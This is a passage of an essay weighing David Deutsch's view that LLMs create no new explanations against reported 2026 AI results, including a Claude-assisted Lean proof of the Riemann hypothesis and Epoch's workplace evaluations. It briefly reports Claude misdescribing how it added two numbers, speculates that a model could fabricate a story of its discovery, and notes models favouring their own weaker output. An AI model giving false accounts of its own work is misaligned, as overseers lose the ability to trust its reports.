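Three weeks after the Sana episode, Deutsch agreed that something a machine did could convince him. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, which draws on a Business Insider report, Sam Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer on 24 September 2025. Axel Springer's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch, its author, live from Oxford. Deutsch said that real intelligence means creating knowledge, not just repeating or remixing it.

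Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it...* gives Altman's reply. He asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity, the theory physicists have long sought to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. In this scenario, the model could also tell the story of how it did so, what problems it had been thinking about and why it decided to work on that one, but it "still just looked like a language model output". Altman asked whether that would be enough to convince Deutsch. SlashGear quotes Deutsch as answering, "I think it would, yes."

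Altman's question supposed that an LLM, GPT-8, had made a discovery, and Deutsch accepted that this could show it was an AGI. If an LLM couldn't be an AGI by definition, the right answer would have been no, whatever GPT-8 had discovered. So his claim that LLMs don't create explanations is about what they can do, and a sufficiently good discovery could overturn it.

Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. Deutsch doesn't require an AGI to match people at most tasks, and Einstein hadn't mastered most subjects either. But Deutsch does rely on his view that creativity is a single ability, so anything that can create one deep explanation could in principle create others. Someone who thinks there are separate kinds of creativity could accept that GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity and still doubt that it was general.

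### What the story adds

Explaining his view of Altman's test, Deutsch said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". Einstein's story shows what Deutsch probably has in mind. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicted with Einstein's special theory of relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel any weight, and he made this the starting point for a new theory. He published a version in 1913 that turned out to be wrong, defended it for two years, and gave it up partly because it didn't account for the orbit of Mercury. Someone who knows this history can see a person choosing a problem, making a guess and learning from its failure, which the final equations alone don't show.

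This is compatible with Deutsch's rejection of tests if a test means checking answers against a specification, because nobody has the right answer to quantum gravity to check GPT-8's against. He said that this achievement, with this history, would convince him, much as the tools of *Homo erectus* do. He didn't say that an AGI would have to achieve it, and almost no human being could.

The weakness is that an LLM can write a plausible story about anything. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the school method when it had used another, and a model can invent a false account of its work on quantum gravity in the same way. Its training data includes many scientists' memoirs, so it could add the usual persistent puzzle and a few wrong turns. The solution itself would be much harder to fake, because nobody has written it down.

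People's accounts of their own discoveries are unreliable too, which is why historians compare them with letters and notebooks. The records could be better for a machine, because a developer can keep every intermediate attempt, see whether the model considered other problems, and check whether it changed course when it said it did. Researchers could also run the model again with its stated reason removed and see whether it still chose quantum gravity. If a user had told it to solve quantum gravity, the choice would not be its own, whatever it said about its fascination with black holes. So a machine's story about its choice can provide some of the evidence Deutsch wants from it, if somebody checks it.

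A physicist has since made a first attempt at the problem with an LLM. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, November 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty spacetime that gives finite results where the usual approximation gives infinite ones. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Chandrasekaran is a researcher at OpenAI and worked with its model GPT-6 Astra over roughly 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that such models process. The work doesn't satisfy Altman's description, because a human physicist was in charge of it and the model has no story of its own about why it took up the problem.

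In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) argues that the physics also falls short. Chandrasekaran solves some of the equations of general relativity first, then turns what remains into a quantum theory. Oppenheim thinks the first step is sound but the result will almost certainly depend on choices made along the way. He also objects that Chandrasekaran assumes the central symmetry of general relativity instead of showing that his theory has it. The argument that the theory reduces to Einstein's when quantum effects are small relies on a Hamiltonian operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

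### Whether anything could count against him

If no behaviour is necessary or sufficient for AGI, Deutsch could go on denying that LLMs are creative whatever they did. This is especially awkward for a follower of Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, makes a similar complaint about a colleague who told him that AI isn't creative because it has never come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that the standard is almost impossible to meet by definition, because a question takes years to become that famous and the best models have been doing independent mathematical research for less than a year.

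Deutsch is less open to this complaint than the colleague. He was already talking about disobedience in 2023, so he didn't invent the requirement to explain away the results of 2026. He also doesn't require a famous question, since a gardener deciding what the garden should be is choosing a problem in his sense. But this makes his criterion harder to apply, because it is much less clear how to check whether a machine cared about a question than whether mathematicians have adopted it.

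His best reply is that people judge explanations by criticism as well as by experiment. Popper thought that one could argue rationally about philosophical theories that no experiment could refute, by asking how well they solve the problems they address. Deutsch told Sana that he takes a rival view seriously if it purports to correct an error in his own, even before he is sure that it does. He doesn't take seriously the suggestion that we are all a dream inside a giant cabbage, because it corrects no error and there are endless others like it.

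The response to the gravity paper shows that such criticism can be exacting. Oppenheim notes that physics has nothing like Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But he published specific objections the day after the paper appeared, and proposed questions for any future candidate, such as whether it derives a black hole's entropy by counting the hole's microscopic states. He also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and compare them with the paper. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solved one, avoided seven, assumed six away and didn't mention the rest. Oppenheim hadn't checked every detail of their work. If the agents were right, LLMs were doing useful criticism, which is half of how Popper says knowledge grows, though Oppenheim had decided what they should criticise.

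The reply works well for Deutsch's general theory of what a person is, but less well for his claim that LLMs create no new explanations, because that claim is about particular machines that people can examine. If nothing those machines did could count against the claim, calling it philosophy would not justify it. Deutsch accepted that something could when he answered Altman as he did. There is still a risk that he could always find a model's story of a great discovery unconvincing, although he had asked for no story in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. He could reduce that risk by saying in advance what records would persuade him that such a story was true.

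## The Riemann hypothesis and the argument from progress

Deutsch told Naval Ravikant that ChatGPT never knows what multiplication is, then added, "So, if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." He guessed that they wouldn't prove it "or anything like it", but might do amazing things while trying.

He didn't say what he would be wrong about. He meant at least his claim that LLMs don't understand mathematics. He probably meant more, because Ravikant had brought up the models' progress in arithmetic as possible evidence that they were getting smarter, and Hall had just asked why GPT-4 wasn't becoming more like a person.

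The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2, apart from some trivial ones. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an easier version. Suppose each whole number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis is that the true count of primes up to n never differs from the count expected under this assumption by much more than the square root of n. Below a million, for example, the expected count is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498.

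The Riemann hypothesis was a sensible problem for Deutsch to pick, because mathematicians didn't expect existing methods to solve it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas.

### The proof

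On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to guide a reader. The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, which concerns primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

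A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had already written a statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one of these programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

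According to Maier, nobody can explain the proof from end to end, including Alpöge. Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he didn't publish it. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes long passages from Alpöge's note describing the work. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier, related problem, which reduces to counting the points on a curve in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point he wanted to count, in the way that (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If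 it is zero m times at each point, there can be at most d/m points, so a large m gives a tight limit.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting, and he steered the work to the right analogous situation. He writes that this led "us" to try chains of theta lifts, an established way of carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift would imitate one repetition of a zero. Claude then suggested that, for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links. Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments.

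Maier credits Claude with the whole idea of the chain, but the quoted passage credits Claude only with the length and attributes the chain itself to "us".

Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LLMs, gives more credit to the human contribution in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He argues that an exceptional mathematician guided the process over months and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. His argument is supported by an earlier attempt, in which Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and it failed, although it found a new result about the zeta function along the way. Deutsch had said that an outcome very much like this might happen.

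But guidance can't account for everything in the proof. Alpöge admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he can hardly have supplied the ideas in parts he doesn't understand. The proof also seems to contain a new technique, a chain of theta lifts that stands in for repeated zeros, although Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in it.

The evidence about who did what comes almost entirely from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude and announced the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut. Lean can't check his account. But there is some reason to believe him, because by crediting Claude with the best idea in the most famous proof of the age, he gives up a great deal of credit he could have claimed himself. Most likely, Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack, and Claude contributed at least one central idea and most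 of the detail.

### "Or anything like it"

Deutsch's guess had failed before November, because it covered more than the Riemann hypothesis. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries the same million-dollar prize as the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians still argue about how much of the credit for that solution belongs to people.

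On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 results. Williams counts 706, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. One result showed that the zeros of the zeta function lie no more than 3/8 from the line where Riemann thought they were. According to Aaronson, this already had most of the consequences of a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline begins with another OpenAI announcement from that day.

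The same release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of practical reach. In his October post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her judgement matters more to Deutsch's argument than the problem's fame, because it counts against his claim about recombination.

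Almost everyone else was surprised too. Days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050. Deutsch's mistake was different, because he had guessed that LLMs wouldn't do it, whereas these forecasters were wrong about when it would happen. This weakens any excuse that people with no Popperian theory about LLMs were surprised too.

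### Has he met his own condition for being wrong?

Deutsch named the problem about three years in advance and worded his claim without exceptions, as Popper asked scientists to do.

Deutsch was talking about what LLMs are incapable of, so if Claude supplied an idea that he thought no LLM could have, it doesn't matter much that Alpöge supplied others. Someone might still object that "they" didn't prove it, since Alpöge did so much, but mathematicians share credit for theorems without anyone concluding that only one of them was thinking.

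The fact that someone else posed the problem doesn't help Deutsch either, because he knew this when he named it. Claude also showed a little independence in its earlier failed attempt. According to Anthropic, it volunteered to write up its unexpected result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is weak evidence that Claude chose a problem for itself, because developers train models to report useful findings and admit uncertainty.

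A better defence starts from Deutsch's requirement that an explanation account for why something is so. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can grasp the ideas that make a theorem true and build on them. Seventeen million uncommented lines don't let them do that. Deutsch could say that Claude has established a fact without explaining it.

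Deutsch would be adding a requirement, though, since in 2023 he said "prove". A proof that nobody has understood may still contain an explanation. Alpöge's remark about the chain is already a small explanation, because it identifies what replaces repeated zeros and how much of it the argument needs. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can distil and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. If they find an idea that was in nobody's earlier work, and that Alpöge didn't have either, Deutsch will find it hard to deny that Claude created it. His claim about recombination will look more plausible if they find an enormous patchwork of known techniques. Williams thinks it is too early to tell.

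Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he calls an amazing use of brute force. The comparison fits the proof's length better than its discovery. Deep Blue examined vast numbers of positions, but blind search would have practically no chance of finding this proof. Something had to suggest promising steps, and Lean then rejected the ones that failed. This looks a good deal like conjecture and criticism, although Lean checks only whether steps are valid, not whether a theorem is interesting or an approach is worth pursuing.

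Deutsch appears to have made no public comment on the proof by early December 2026, so these are only replies he could make. Altman's quantum gravity test is more demanding than the Riemann condition because the model must also explain why it chose the problem. Deutsch accepted that test more than a year before the proof, so it isn't an excuse made up afterwards, but he didn't say it replaced what he had told Ravikant.

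### Do minds differ in degree?

The mathematics of 2026 also strengthens a wider objection, that if intelligence comes in degrees, steadily harder achievements look like progress toward AGI. Deutsch thinks it doesn't come in degrees, because an entity either can create explanations or can't. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged him on this in *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, an interview from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released.

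Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. He said they lacked the knowledge and the wish to acquire it, just as Hall could learn Mandarin but will never want to enough. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that the hardware differs. Deutsch answered that such studies fail to control for countless things, and that parents might be responding to some unidentified trait.

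That answer is weak, because an unidentified trait could explain away almost any finding about heredity. But the twin studies don't refute his main claim either, because they measure how well people do on tests, and his claim is about what people could understand in principle.

Patel also described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, apparently testing a theory about how doors open. Deutsch compared the cat to a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest it has never seen. He said that the wolf's genes contain a very sophisticated program for turning new surroundings into suitable behaviour, but that the wolf can't tell a story about the chase. Patel remained unconvinced, and in his essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* he rejected the universal explainer hypothesis because "it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid".

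Deutsch could well describe an LLM as he describes the wolf. Training would play the part of evolution, and the model would meet new questions with knowledge it already had. He denied that the wolf is creative because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. But this can't be the difference between wolves and people. On his view a human mind is a program too, so an exact copy of Einstein in exactly Einstein's circumstances would presumably also have arrived at general relativity. The remaining difference is how far the result lies from anything the program's history prepared it for. While a new forest is much like an old one, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a long way from anything in Claude's training data, though how far depends on what mathematicians eventually find in the proof.

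### Brilliant at proofs, mediocre at office work

The best recent evidence for Deutsch's view comes from much more ordinary tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave models work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge a person's. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

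This is close to what we'd expect from Deutsch's account. Ravikant made a similar complaint in 2023, that ChatGPT was good at adding words but bad at summarising, because it dropped and kept the wrong things. Deutsch said then that he hadn't tried using it to summarise. LLMs have since gone from unreliable sums to the Riemann hypothesis, but after three years of improvement they still have this weakness.

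Marcus explains this unevenness by pointing out that Alpöge and Claude could rely on Lean to check their work, and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Research planning has nothing similar. If a system does brilliantly where a machine can check its answers, but much less well where somebody has to judge what matters, it doesn't seem to have a general ability to create explanations.

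Deutsch can't rely too heavily on this, though, given what he told Patel about people who can't make sense of a driving licence. If failing at an easy task doesn't show that a person lacks creativity, it doesn't show that a model does. Epoch's findings count against the models only if there is reason to think that they had the knowledge they needed and still couldn't use it. The most suggestive finding is their habit of settling for a first attempt, because Deutsch thinks that criticising one's own guesses is half of creativity.

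### Not an AGI, not a step toward one, not soon

Arguments about progress often conflate three claims: that LLMs are not AGIs, that improving them won't produce an AGI, and that AGI is far off. Deutsch asserts the first two but doesn't put a date on AGI. When Ravikant told him that researchers in Silicon Valley expected it in five to ten years, he explained why he doesn't believe in superintelligence and didn't address the forecast. He has said that he doesn't think anyone is near it, but that describes the present state of knowledge. Predicting a date would be hard to reconcile with Popper's argument that nobody can predict a discovery without already having made it.

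The Riemann proof is most relevant to whether improving LLMs could produce an AGI. Deutsch regards creativity as a single ability, so if Claude created an explanation in number theory, he can't easily treat that as a specialised talent, as Marcus can. For the same reason, he would have trouble denying that Claude is already an AGI.

Deutsch denies that an LLM will turn into an AGI through further improvement of the same kind. But he also believes that LLMs will greatly speed up progress and that AGI requires a new idea, so he should expect LLMs to help people find that idea sooner.

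In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGIs, but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. He bases his estimate on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for something is about as long as the time that has already passed. In its usual form, if a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another t years is a/(a + t). The chance of a new breakthrough is therefore 50% within another a years and 25% within a third of that time. The design behind LLMs is nine years old and modern deep learning is sixteen, so Alexander gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three to five years.

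He is answering Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who think the field needs a different kind of machine learning. Deutsch, however, wants a new philosophical theory of what general intelligence is. The last idea of that depth was universality, which Turing described in 1936, ninety years ago. If one applies the rule from that date, the chance of a comparable idea reaches 25% only in 2056. The estimate depends almost entirely on which past breakthrough one takes as the model for the next.

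Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would spread quickly, because the laboratories already have the computers to train it on a large scale. Deutsch's doubt that an AGI will need much computing power strengthens this point, since whoever had the missing idea could probably run the program on existing machines.
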